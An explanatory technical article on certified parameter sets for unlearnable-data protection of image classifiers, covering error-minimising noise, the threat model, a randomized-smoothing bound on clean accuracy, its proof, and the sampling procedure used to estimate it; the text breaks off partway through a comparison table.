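# Certified parameter sets for classifiers: how they are defined, how large they can be, and what they guarantee

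## Protected data, unknown classifiers and the attackers in question

A certified parameter set is a set of possible trained classifiers with a proven limit on their accuracy. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they determine the label the classifier gives to every input. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters.

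Certified parameter sets come from research on protecting published data. People who put photographs online may not want strangers to train classifiers on them, and one defence is to alter the photographs slightly before release so that training on them fails. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how badly such training fails. They define a region of parameters and bound the accuracy of classifiers drawn from it.

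### How a small alteration blocks learning

The altered photographs are unlearnable examples, meaning training data that looks normal to people but produces classifiers that do badly on unaltered data. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists other names for the technique, including availability attacks, generalization attacks and delusive attacks. The usual measure of its effect is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that a classifier labels correctly.

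Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the best-known recipe, error-minimising noise (EMN). The defender trains a classifier for a few steps on the altered images, which lowers its loss, the penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Then the defender holds the classifier still and adjusts the alteration to lower the same loss further, keeping every pixel within 8/255 of its original value, a change too small for people to notice. The two steps alternate until the classifier makes few errors on the altered images. In symbols, the defender solves

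$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the alteration, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss.

Making training easier can sabotage it, because the parameters change little once the loss is close to zero. If the alteration alone brings the loss that low, the model learns little from the content of the photograph. The alteration can differ from image to image (sample-wise) or be the same for every image in a class (class-wise). Huang and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing scores 10%. A ResNet-18 reached about 95% clean accuracy after training on the original images, 19.93% after training on sample-wise noise and 16.42% on class-wise noise.

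Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, gave the leading explanation, which is that the alterations act as shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass can fail to recognise a cow without the grass. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model, little more than a weighted sum of pixel values, to the alterations alone. It matched error-minimising noise to the right labels 100% of the time, compared with 49.9% for clean images. Without using optimisation, they then made simple patterns that a linear model could separate. Added to training images, these patterns protected the data about as well as the elaborate methods did.

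An easy path from alteration to label is therefore enough to spoil training, but not every effective alteration works this way, and the classifier may also learn other things. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that autoregressive noise protects data even though a linear model separates it less well (39.58%) than clean images (53.88%). They also took networks trained on protected data and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. With adversarial poisoning, one kind of protection, accuracy reached 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for a network with random weights, so the network had learned a good deal about the real images. With class-wise error-minimising noise, accuracy was 34.09%, no better than with random weights. The claim that the classifier never learns the real features is therefore close to right for the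 type of noise that Wang and colleagues build on, but wrong for several others.

In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) observed that linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 still reach over 30% accuracy, while deep networks can drop to about 10%. If linear shortcuts fully explained the protection, linear classifiers should be harmed at least as much as deep networks. They propose that effective alterations reduce the mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between a network's internal features for clean images and those for protected images, and that this reduction grows with depth.

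### Why a low test score is not a limit

Suppose the defender alters a dataset, trains a ResNet-18 on it and measures 10.62% clean accuracy. That is a real figure, from a test of PUE, the variant of error-minimising noise that Wang and colleagues developed. It describes one architecture, one training method and one random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the images. The attacker, meaning whoever trains an unauthorised classifier, chooses all three without telling the defender. Wang and colleagues also trained on the same kind of protected data with other standard methods:

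| Training method | Clean accuracy, PUE-protected CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.62% | 94.90% |
| CutOut (blanks out a patch of each image) | 12.05% | 95.18% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 24.66% | 95.21% |
| Fast AutoAugment (applies a searched-for mix of image transformations) | 35.33% | 95.14% |
| Adversarial training (trains on images perturbed to raise the loss) | 85.03% | 84.97% |

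The protection has no visible effect in the last row. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about ten points even with the original images, and an attacker who accepts that loss does as well with the protected images as with the originals.

The classifier's starting weights also affect how well the data is protected. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, on CIFAR-10 images altered with error-minimising noise. ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy. VGG-11, an older architecture, reached 80.90%, not far below the 88.39% it gets from clean data. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, which suggests that pretraining weakened the protection. Their new alteration holds the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40%, but that figure also comes from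 particular runs.

Each run finds a classifier that an attacker could have, so the highest score so far is a lower bound on the best possible score. The defender needs an upper bound, which more runs would not provide. In the slides for their conference talk, Wang and colleagues consider estimating it by training with different models and algorithms millions of times, and call that "not a wise move". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of such protections, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, that the owner fixes the alteration at release and cannot optimise it again afterwards, while attackers can keep adapting. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) criticises existing methods as heuristics without a formal guarantee.

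### From training procedures to points

Nobody can list all training procedures, including those not yet invented, but each one produces a vector $\hat\theta$ of $d$ numbers, which is a point in $d$-dimensional parameter space. For a given architecture and test set, clean accuracy depends only on that point. Two attackers who reach the same point have the same classifier, even if one used adversarial training and the other used ordinary training with a lucky seed. Wang and colleagues therefore bound accuracy over a region of parameter space, so their proof doesn't depend on the training procedure.

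The defender no longer has to know how the attacker trains, but needs some reason to believe that the training will end inside the certified region, and the proof does not provide one. The guarantee also still depends on the architecture. A ResNet-50 has more parameters than a ResNet-18, so its weights lie in a different space, and a region certified for ResNet-18 does not apply to them. Wang and colleagues certified the two separately.

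With parameters as the object, they could define the quantity that the defender would ideally know. Let $\Theta$ be the space of parameters that some learning algorithm might arrive at from the protected data. For each point $\theta$ in it, let $A(\theta)$ be the clean accuracy of the classifier with those parameters, measured on unaltered data from the same source. True Learnability is the highest clean accuracy anywhere in the space:

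$$L(\Theta)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta} A(\theta).$$ If $\Theta$ held just three classifiers, scoring 11%, 14% and 62%, the True Learnability would be 62%, even if ordinary training nearly always produced the first. The defender wants this number to be low, and the ideal alteration is the one that makes it lowest.

No one can compute the highest accuracy over $\Theta$ for a real network. The defender does not know $\Theta$, since that would mean knowing which parameters every possible algorithm could reach. Even a fully specified $\Theta$ would be too large to search. If each of 11 million parameters could take only two values, the number of combinations would have more than three million digits. Accuracy also gives a search little guidance, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every label unchanged. Training follows the loss instead and finds good classifiers, but it cannot show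 that no better one exists. If $\Theta$ is the whole parameter space, it also includes classifiers that do not depend on the protected data, which is one of the limits of certification.

Wang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee over a smaller parameter space. They consider random draws of parameters centred on, or within a fixed distance of, those of a surrogate classifier that the defender trains on the protected data. Their accuracy bound for these draws holds with a chosen probability.

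### What each side has

The threat model, a description of what each side can do, starts with two datasets from the same source. Wang and colleagues' example is portraits that people are about to post on Facebook and a hospital's patient records with photographs. The worry is that a classifier trained on the portraits will work on the records.

The defender holds the data to be published and can alter it freely before release. The defender also has full access to the surrogate, including the ability to change its weights, and may train it on finished protected data or develop the surrogate and the data together. To measure accuracy, the defender needs either the clean test set or a way to sample from the same source. If a third party such as the hospital keeps the real test set private, the defender has to sample, and the bound then includes an extra margin for sampling error. The defender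 never sees the attacker's classifier and does not know how the attacker trains it.

The attacker obtains the protected data with its labels but not the alteration itself. This secrecy matters because the alteration also serves as a key. Wang and colleagues suggest giving it to legitimate users, who can use it to make the data learnable again. The secret is hard to keep when the noise is class-wise, as it is in all of Wang and colleagues' main experiments. Yu and colleagues warn that one leaked original could expose the alteration on every related image. Without any leaked originals, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear model on the protected images, took the directions it had learned as an estimate of the noise, and removed them.

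An attacker might also have clean data. Huang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained only on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 84.30% accuracy, and 86.85% when they added the other four fifths protected with sample-wise noise. The protected images added little, as intended, but the classifier was already fairly accurate without them. A low bound on what a classifier can learn from protected data is therefore most useful against an attacker who has few other examples.

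Wang and colleagues sort attackers by where their trained parameters lie.

- A general attacker may have parameters anywhere in the $d$-dimensional space. Nearly every real attacker belongs here, and no proof covers the whole class.
- A certifiable attacker is a general attacker whose parameters fall inside the certified parameter set. The accuracy bound applies to this group only.
- A recovery attacker takes a classifier trained on protected data and fine-tunes it with some clean data, keeping the parameters within a fixed distance of where they started. The restriction has a practical motive in federated learning, where many participants send weights to a central server and a participant whose weights move too far may set off an outlier detector.

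The recovery attacker serves mainly to measure how much accuracy can be found close to a poisoned classifier. This helps in judging whether a certified bound is tight and how well the protection works where no bound applies. In the long term, the defender aims to enlarge the certified set to cover more general attackers.

Zhang and colleagues classify PUE as a white-box method with no evidence of deployment. On their scale, white-box means that the protector builds and checks the protection against the target model itself. This label does not match the threat model, in which the defender has no access to the target, but it fairly describes the certificate, which covers models in the neighbourhood of one the defender already holds.

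### Distance, noise and quantiles

The construction of the set uses three ordinary ideas from geometry and statistics, two of which behave in unfamiliar ways because of the number of dimensions.

The Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between two parameter vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Between $(0.4, -1.0, 2.0)$ and $(0.7, -0.6, 2.0)$ the differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. Small changes to many entries can add up to a large distance. Shifting each of 11 million parameters by 0.001 moves the vector by about 3.3, which is farther than shifting a single parameter by 3.

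Gaussian noise is random variation that follows a bell curve, whose width is set by the standard deviation, $\sigma$. If a weight equals 0.40 and the noise has $\sigma = 0.25$, about two thirds of draws land between 0.15 and 0.65. The Gaussian that Wang and colleagues use adds a separate draw to every parameter. Each weight usually stays near its original value, but the vector of all $d$ parameters moves a distance of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, that distance is about 0.5 for four parameters and about 829 for 11 million. In the larger case, almost every draw falls within one unit of that distance, so the draws lie in a thin shell around the original vector.

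The 0.9 quantile of a set of scores is the smallest value that at least 90% of them do not exceed. If ten classifiers have clean accuracies of 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 62%, the 0.9 quantile is 14%, while the maximum, which True Learnability requires, is 62%. A modest random sample is enough to estimate a quantile, but the maximum may depend on a single classifier that the sample misses.

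## Defining the set and proving the bound

To see how classifiers near the surrogate behave, the defender can make many copies of it, add Gaussian noise to all the parameters of each copy, and measure each copy's clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues summarise these accuracies by one of their quantiles. They then prove that a somewhat higher quantile, computed only from copies of the surrogate, also limits the accuracy of classifiers drawn by adding noise to other nearby parameters.

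### The quantile function

For any point $\theta$ in parameter space, the quantile function is

$$h_q(\theta)=\inf\{\,t:\ \Pr[A(\theta+\epsilon)\le t]\ge q\,\},\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

$A(\theta+\epsilon)$ is the clean accuracy of one noisy copy, and "inf" means the smallest $t$ that meets the condition, so $h_q(\theta)$ is the $q$ quantile of the noisy copies' accuracies. If $q=0.9$ and $h_q(\theta)=12\%$, at least 90% of noisy copies have a clean accuracy of 12% or less.

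Accuracy jumps unpredictably as the weights change, but the share of noisy copies that stay under a given accuracy changes gradually as the centre moves. This is because two Gaussians with nearby centres overlap heavily. The noise therefore makes the problem tractable, and its smoothing effect is why Wang and colleagues call $h_q$ a smoothing function.

The probability $q$ has to be below 1 because a Gaussian gives every region of the space some probability, however small. With $q=1$, the function would return the highest accuracy found anywhere, apart from sets of zero probability, so its value would be the same for every centre. With $q=0.9$, the function excludes the best tenth of the draws, so its value can reflect the accuracy around a particular centre.

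### The set and the theorem

The value $h_q(\hat\theta)$ describes noisy copies of the surrogate $\hat\theta$ and nothing else. Wang and colleagues want to cover more, so they let the centre of the Gaussian move by a shift $v$, a vector whose Euclidean length is at most the certified radius $\eta$. The certified parameter set is

$$\hat\Theta=\{\,\theta\ |\ \theta\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta+v,\ \sigma^2 I),\ \ \|v\|\le\eta\,\}.$$

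To produce a member, choose any allowed shift, move the centre there, and draw one parameter vector from the Gaussian around it. The defender can't measure the accuracy quantile at every shifted centre, since there are infinitely many. Theorem 1 makes this unnecessary. For every shift $v$ of length at most $\eta$,

$$h_q(\hat\theta+v)\ \le\ h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta),\qquad \bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right).$$

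$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies at or below $z$, and its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a share back to a position. The right-hand side of the inequality is the certified bound, and it involves only noisy copies of the surrogate, which the defender has.

When $q=0.9$ and $\eta=\sigma$, the defender looks up the 98.87% quantile of the surrogate's noisy copies, which is an upper bound on the 90% quantile at every allowed centre. The 98.87% comes from the standard normal distribution, 90% of which lies below 1.28. Adding $\eta/\sigma=1$ gives 2.28, and 98.87% of the distribution lies below that.

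| $\eta/\sigma$ | $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)+\eta/\sigma$ | $\bar q$ | Largest share of the surrogate's noisy copies that may exceed the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 0.9000 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 0.9626 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.9887 | 1.1% |
| 1.25 | 2.53 | 0.9943 | 0.6% |

The last row uses $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$, one of Wang and colleagues' settings. As the radius grows, the bound depends on rarer and better noisy copies, and estimating a more extreme quantile takes more draws. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so $\bar q$ is the same for a classifier with one weight as for one with 11 million.

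### An example with one parameter

Suppose a classifier has a single parameter, the surrogate sits at 0, and $\sigma=\eta=1$. The made-up accuracy curve has four steps. It is 10% for parameters below 1, then 20% up to 2, 50% up to 3, and 80% beyond 3. The shares of draws that land on each step come straight from a table of the bell curve:

| Parameter | Accuracy | Centre at 0 (surrogate) | Centre at 1 | Centre at −1 |
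|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 10% | 84.13% | 50.00% | 97.72% |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 13.59% | 34.13% | 2.14% |
| 2 to 3 | 50% | 2.14% | 13.59% | 0.13% |
| Above 3 | 80% | 0.13% | 2.28% | under 0.01% |

At the surrogate, 97.72% of draws have a score of 20% or less, so the ordinary 0.9 quantile is 20%. This limit doesn't hold for the whole set, because with the centre at 1, only 84.13% of draws have a score of 20% or less, which is less than the required 90%.

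The theorem uses the 0.9887 quantile at the surrogate instead. There, 97.72% of draws score 20% or less and 99.87% score 50% or less, so the certified bound is 50%. The bound holds at the centre 1, where 97.72% of draws score 50% or less, and at −1, where the 0.9 quantile is only 10%. Halving the radius to 0.5 lowers the required quantile to 0.9626, and the bound falls to 20%.

Parameters above 3 still give 80% accuracy. When the centre is 1, one draw in 44 is above 3. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows up to a tenth of the draws to exceed the bound by any amount.

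### The proof

Let $b=h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta)$ be the certified bound, and let $S$ be the region of parameter space where accuracy is at most $b$. In the example, $S$ is everything below 3. By the definition of the quantile, a noisy copy of the surrogate is in $S$ with probability at least $\bar q$.

Now move the centre by $v$. The region stays where it is, but the draws move, so the probability of landing in $S$ may fall. The proof needs a limit on this fall. Write $P_0(S)$ for the probability before the move and $P_v(S)$ for the probability after it. The limit is

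$$P_v(S)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_0(S))-\frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In other words, if probabilities are converted into positions on the bell curve, moving the centre by one $\sigma$ can lower the position by at most 1. The rest is substitution. $P_0(S)$ is at least $\bar q$ and $\|v\|$ is at most $\eta$, so

$$P_v(S)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar q)-\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)=q.$$

The last equality holds by the choice of $\bar q$, whose formula adds $\eta/\sigma$ in advance to offset the most that the shift can take away. Therefore, at least a share $q$ of the draws around the new centre score $b$ or less. The quantile $h_q(\hat\theta+v)$ is the smallest number with that property, so it is at most $b$.

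The published proof needs a small repair. Wang and colleagues treat the probability of $S$ under the original Gaussian as exactly $\bar q$. Accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images changes in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so the probability can jump past $\bar q$ from one step to the next. The probability is therefore at least $\bar q$, which is all the proof requires.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

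The whole proof depends on the limit on how far the probability can fall. That limit comes from the region with the lowest probability after the move, among all regions that had the same probability before it.

Compare how densely the two Gaussians cover a given point $\theta$. The new density divided by the old one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{v\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta)-\tfrac12\|v\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

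The term $v\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta)$ grows as $\theta$ lies farther in the direction of the shift, so the ratio is high for points far ahead of the old centre and low for points behind it, since the Gaussian is moving away from them. The ratio does not depend on position perpendicular to the shift, so the number of dimensions does not matter and the one-parameter example captures the general case.

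The worst region contains the required amount of old probability and as little new probability as possible. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes a greedy procedure for building it, which ranks points by the ratio of old density to new, adds those with the highest ratio first, and stops when the region holds the required old probability. Here the ratio is highest at the back, relative to the direction of the shift, so the region fills from back to front. The result is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat cut at right angles to the shift.

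The probability of a half-space depends only on the distance from the centre to the cut. If the half-space has probability $p$ before the move, its cut lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the old centre. The move reduces this distance by $\|v\|$. Dividing the remaining distance by $\sigma$ and applying $\Phi$ gives the formula in the proof. For example, with $p=0.9887$ the cut starts 2.28 standard deviations ahead. A shift of one standard deviation leaves 1.28, and the probability drops to 0.9.

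No other region with the same $p$ has a lower probability under the new distribution. Such a region would have to leave out part of the half-space and replace it with points beyond the cut that have the same total probability under the original distribution. Every point beyond the cut has a higher ratio than every point behind it, so the replacement adds more probability under the new distribution than it removes.

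The worst case is a parameter space in which all the accurate classifiers lie beyond a flat boundary and the centre shifts directly towards it. The four-step curve was of this kind, which is why its bound of 50% was reached. For other curves, the bound is loose. Suppose accuracy is 20% between −2.5 and 2.5 and 50% outside that range, with the same $\sigma$, $\eta$ and $q$. With the centre at the surrogate, 1.24% of draws fall outside the range. This is just over the 1.13% that can lie above the 0.9887 quantile, so the certified bound is 50%. Yet moving the centre to 1 raises the share outside only to 6.7%, and the 0.9 quantile stays at 20% for every allowed centre. The bound is higher because it must also hold if the whole 1.24% lies on one side, in which case the same shift would raise it to 10.7%.

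The proof uses no information that would rule out the worst-case arrangement, although there is no reason to think real networks are arranged that way. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that, for smoothing certificates in general, the only property of the function that affects the worst-case limit is its smoothed value at the starting point. Two surrogates with quite different surroundings therefore get the same guarantee if the same share of their noisy copies stays below the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues showed that such limits can be tightened by assuming that the classifier is built from decision trees. Theorem 1 makes no such assumption about neural networks, so it holds for any architecture but cannot use a particular architecture's structure to tighten the limit.

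### From images to parameters

The argument comes from research on adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a classifier give it the wrong label. Randomised smoothing defends against them by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifying each noisy version, and taking the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't change the winner. Earlier proofs, based on differential privacy and information theory, gave radii smaller than the true ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the half-space argument to find the exact radius. With two classes, if the winning label has probability $p$, no change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can make it lose. They also proved that the vote probabilities alone can't certify a larger radius. Their worst case follows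 from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which gives the best test for distinguishing two hypotheses.

Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, state the result in the form that Wang and colleagues cite. Averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise, then applying $\Phi^{-1}$, gives a quantity that can't change faster than a fixed rate as the centre of the noise moves. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, gives the rate as $1/\sigma$ and notes that the function only has to be measurable, the minimal condition for its probabilities to make sense. In the proof of Theorem 1, the function is 1 where accuracy is at most $b$ and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the probability of landing in $S$.

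The conversion by $\Phi^{-1}$ makes the bound usable for much larger $\eta$. Salman and colleagues also proved, without this conversion, that the averaged function changes by at most about 0.80 for each $\sigma$ moved. With $q=0.9$ and $\eta/\sigma=0.5$, this simpler bound would require a quantile of $0.9+0.4=1.3$, which does not exist. At $q=0.9$, it stops working once $\eta$ exceeds about an eighth of $\sigma$.

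Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) moved from averages to quantiles in *Detection as Regression* to certify object detectors, which output box coordinates rather than single labels. A few extreme outputs can shift an average of coordinates a lot but barely affect a median. Chiang and colleagues proved that percentiles of the noisy outputs obey the same kind of limit, with the same formula for $\bar q$. The proof of Theorem 1 follows theirs almost line by line. Wang and colleagues replaced the image with the parameter vector and the box coordinate with clean accuracy.

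Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, so one could also bound its average here, but that bound would be much weaker. Suppose every noisy copy of the surrogate scores exactly 10%. The average is then 10%, and for $\eta=\sigma$ the best limit on the average at a shifted centre is $\Phi(-1.28+1)$, or 39%. The limit is this high because an average of 10% could also come from a tenth of the classifiers being perfect and the rest scoring zero. The quantile bound is only 10%, because it depends on how tightly the scores cluster. It also applies to the accuracy of an individual draw, which is closer to what a defender cares about than an average over many classifiers.

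The guarantee also applies less directly in parameter space than in the work of Cohen and colleagues. There, the smoothed classifier is the one people use. It takes a vote on every image, and the winning label is fixed within the certified radius. Theorem 1 likewise gives a firm limit on $h_q$ at every centre within the radius, but an attacker uses a single classifier, with accuracy $A(\theta)$, rather than $h_q$. The theorem limits that accuracy only through the probability of drawing it.

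### What the theorem proves

Written out in full, the guarantee is

$$\text{for every } v \text{ with } \|v\|\le\eta:\qquad \Pr_{\epsilon}\big[A(\hat\theta+v+\epsilon)\le b\big]\ \ge\ q.$$

The theorem assumes that the shift $v$ is fixed before the noise is drawn at random. For each shift within the radius, accuracy then stays under the bound with probability at least $q$. The theorem does not assert that, once the noise is drawn, every shift within the radius keeps accuracy under the bound. It therefore does not cover someone who sees the noise before choosing $v$, or an attacker who searches for good parameters instead of drawing them at random.

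The shift can be chosen at random, as long as the choice is independent of the noise. For each possible centre, a draw stays under the bound with probability at least $q$, so the same is true when the centre is random. This probability applies to a single draw. With $q=0.9$, the probability that ten independent draws all stay under the bound is only guaranteed to be at least $0.9^{10}$, about 35%.

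The theorem also does not limit accuracy at any particular point. If we change the four-step curve only at the parameter 0.5, setting the accuracy there to 100%, no share in the table changes, because a single point has zero probability under a Gaussian. The certified bound remains 50%, although a perfect classifier now lies well within the radius. The guarantee does not cover even the surrogate's own accuracy, though the defender can measure it.

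*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey that two of the original authors helped write, defines the general aim of protection as keeping a trained model's performance low with high probability, where the parameters come from a randomised learning algorithm. That probability is over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. The probability in Theorem 1 is over Gaussian noise that the defender specifies. The two agree only if the trained parameters happen to be distributed like one of the Gaussians in the set or a mixture of them, and the theorem gives no evidence that they are.

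The protected data also affects the bound only indirectly, through the surrogate trained on it, and does not appear in the inequality. The theorem would still hold for a surrogate with random weights. Its noisy copies would mostly score near chance, so the bound would be low, but this would not be evidence about the data.

### Why "set" is a misleading word

Taken literally, the certified parameter set contains every parameter vector. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so any vector is a possible draw from $\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\sigma^2 I)$, even with $\eta=0$. This includes the weights of an excellent classifier with the same architecture trained on clean data.

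Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the set seems to cover the whole space, but write that they consider only parameters with "a sufficiently large probability of being sampled". They do not say how large is sufficient, and a cut-off would not make the guarantee apply to individual parameters. The theorem limits the total probability of drawing a classifier whose accuracy exceeds the bound, but it does not show where those classifiers lie, so a region that contains nearly all the draws may also contain accurate classifiers. Elsewhere they describe the set as "an infinite Gaussian mixture", which is closer to the mathematics, because the object is a family of probability distributions, one for each allowed shift.

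This affects how to read their summary of the result, that if a classifier's trained parameters are in the set, its accuracy will not exceed the bound, with probability at least $q$. A trained classifier's accuracy either exceeds the bound or doesn't, so the probability applies only to the process that produced its parameters. "In the set" therefore has to mean that the parameters were drawn from one of these Gaussians or from a mixture of them.

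The word "radius" can mislead in a similar way. $\eta$ limits how far the Gaussian's centre moves, but the classifiers drawn from it typically land much farther away, about 829 units from the centre for a ResNet-18 with $\sigma=0.25$. Moving the centre by 0.25 changes their typical distance from the surrogate by less than a thousandth of a unit. A classifier at distance 0.1 from the surrogate is inside the radius, but it is much closer to the surrogate than a typical draw from any Gaussian in the family.

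The set would have a boundary if each parameter moved by a uniformly random amount between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, because every draw would stay inside a box around the centre. Lee and colleagues worked out the certificate for uniform noise on inputs and judged the radius inadequate. If changes are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the certified radius can never exceed $\gamma$. If they are measured by the largest change to any one coordinate, the radius shrinks as the number of coordinates grows. For 11 million coordinates, Lee and colleagues' formula gives about an eight-millionth of $\gamma$, even when every noisy copy gives the same prediction. Gaussian noise allows a useful shift in so many dimensions because neighbouring Gaussians overlap everywhere, but this overlap also leaves the set without a boundary.

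## Computing the bound from random draws

Theorem 1 reduces the certified bound to one number, the $\bar q$ quantile of the accuracies of the surrogate's noisy copies. No formula gives this number for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling noisy copies. Because a sample can make the estimate too low, Wang and colleagues sort the sampled accuracies and report one near the top of the list, high enough that it is probably at least the true quantile.

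### The procedure

The defender starts with the trained surrogate $\hat\theta$ and chooses the smoothing noise $\sigma$, the certified radius $\eta$, the guarantee level $q$, the number of draws $n$ and an error probability $\alpha$. The steps are then:

1. Draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every parameter and add it to $\hat\theta$.
2. Run the resulting classifier on the clean test set and record its accuracy.
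3. Repeat until there are $n$ accuracies, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Compute $\bar q$ from $q$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$ with the formula in Theorem 1.
5. Find the smallest rank $k$ for which the $k$-th score is at least the true $\bar q$ quantile with confidence $1-\alpha$ or more.
6. Report the $k$-th score as the certified bound, or abstain if no rank up to $n$ is high enough.

Step 2 takes nearly all the computing time. Steps 4 and 5 do not use the scores, so the defender can work out the rank before drawing anything. Wang and colleagues use $n=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $q=0.9$.

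The rank has to be higher than the one that matches the quantile. For $\bar q=0.9887$ and 1,000 draws, the matching rank is 989. The 989th score is a fair estimate of the quantile but a poor upper bound, because it falls below the true value about 55% of the time. The defender wants this to happen at most 1% of the time.

### Finding the rank

Let $Q$ be the true $\bar q$ quantile. By the definition of a quantile, a single draw scores below $Q$ with probability at most $\bar q$. The $k$-th score in the sorted list is below $Q$ only if at least $k$ of the draws are. In the worst case, the number of draws below $Q$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\bar q$. Writing $a_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th score,

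$$\Pr[a_{(k)}\ge Q]\ \ge\ \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar q^{\,i}(1-\bar q)^{n-i}.$$

The sum is the probability that at most $k-1$ draws fall below $Q$. The draws must be independent, but the accuracies can follow any distribution, including one with clusters, a long tail or ties.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.25$, $\bar q$ is 0.9887, so each draw has a probability of about 1.13% of reaching $Q$. On average, 11.3 of the 1,000 draws do. The probability that three or fewer do is 0.39%, so the defender can discard the three highest scores and report the fourth highest, which is the 997th in the sorted list. The probability that four or fewer do is 1.23%, so discarding a fourth score would bring the error probability above 1%.

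With $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1.0$, $\bar q$ rises to 0.9943 and only 5.7 draws reach $Q$ on average. The probability that none do is 0.34%, but the probability that at most one does is 2.26%. The defender therefore can't discard any scores, so the bound is the largest of the 1,000.

Suppose the six highest of the 1,000 scores are 11.9, 12.0, 12.1, 12.4, 13.0 and 15.2%. The certified bound when $\eta=\sigma$ is the 997th score, 12.1%. If the defender keeps the same noise and raises $\eta$ to $1.25\sigma$, the bound becomes the highest score, 15.2%. This bound is valid at that radius, but it can vary a lot between runs, and another 1,000 draws might give 13% or 20%.

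The result involves two different probabilities. The 99% confidence refers to the defender's random sample: the reported score is below the true quantile in at most 1% of runs. The 90% guarantee level is the probability that a classifier drawn from the certified parameter set stays within the bound. Drawing more copies lets the defender be more confident, but 10% of classifiers may still exceed the bound.

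### Two errors in the printed algorithm

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues print sums the binomial terms from $i=1$ to $k$, but the correct sum runs from $0$ to $k-1$. Omitting the $i=0$ term makes no practical difference, because the probability that all 1,000 draws reach the quantile is negligible. Including the $i=k$ term does matter, because it treats the bound as holding when exactly $k$ draws fall below $Q$. The bound fails in that case, since the $k$-th score is below $Q$.

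For example, the larger of two randomly drawn scores reaches the 0.9887 quantile with a probability of about $1-0.9887^2$, or 2.2%, whereas the printed sum gives 99.99%.

The mistake appears to come from Chiang and colleagues, whose percentile argument Wang and colleagues adapted. Chiang and colleagues split the event that the quantile is at or below a given score into cases by which two neighbouring scores it lies between. If it lies between scores $i-1$ and $i$, then $i-1$ draws are below it, but their formula uses the binomial probability for $i$. This hardly affects their own results. They bound medians of box coordinates with 2,000 draws at 99.999% confidence, and at their settings the reported rank is about 100 places from the top, where neighbouring values tend to be close together. Wang and colleagues use the top few scores, where an error of one rank can make a visible difference.

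The table compares the two sums for $n=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $q=0.9$. For each sum, it gives the smallest rank that passes and then the true confidence at that rank.

| $\eta/\sigma$ | $\bar q$ | Correct sum | Printed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 922 (99.0%) | 921 (98.7%) |
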